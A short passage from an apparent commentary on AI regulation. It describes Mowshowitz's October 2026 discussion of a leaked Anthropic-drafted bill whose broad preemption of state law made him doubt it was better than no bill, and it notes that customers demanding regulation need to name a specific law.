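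Customers who make such a demand have to specify which law they mean. In October 2026 Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. It was stronger than an earlier proposal in some ways, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic could have promoted that bill and truthfully told customers that it supported regulation.
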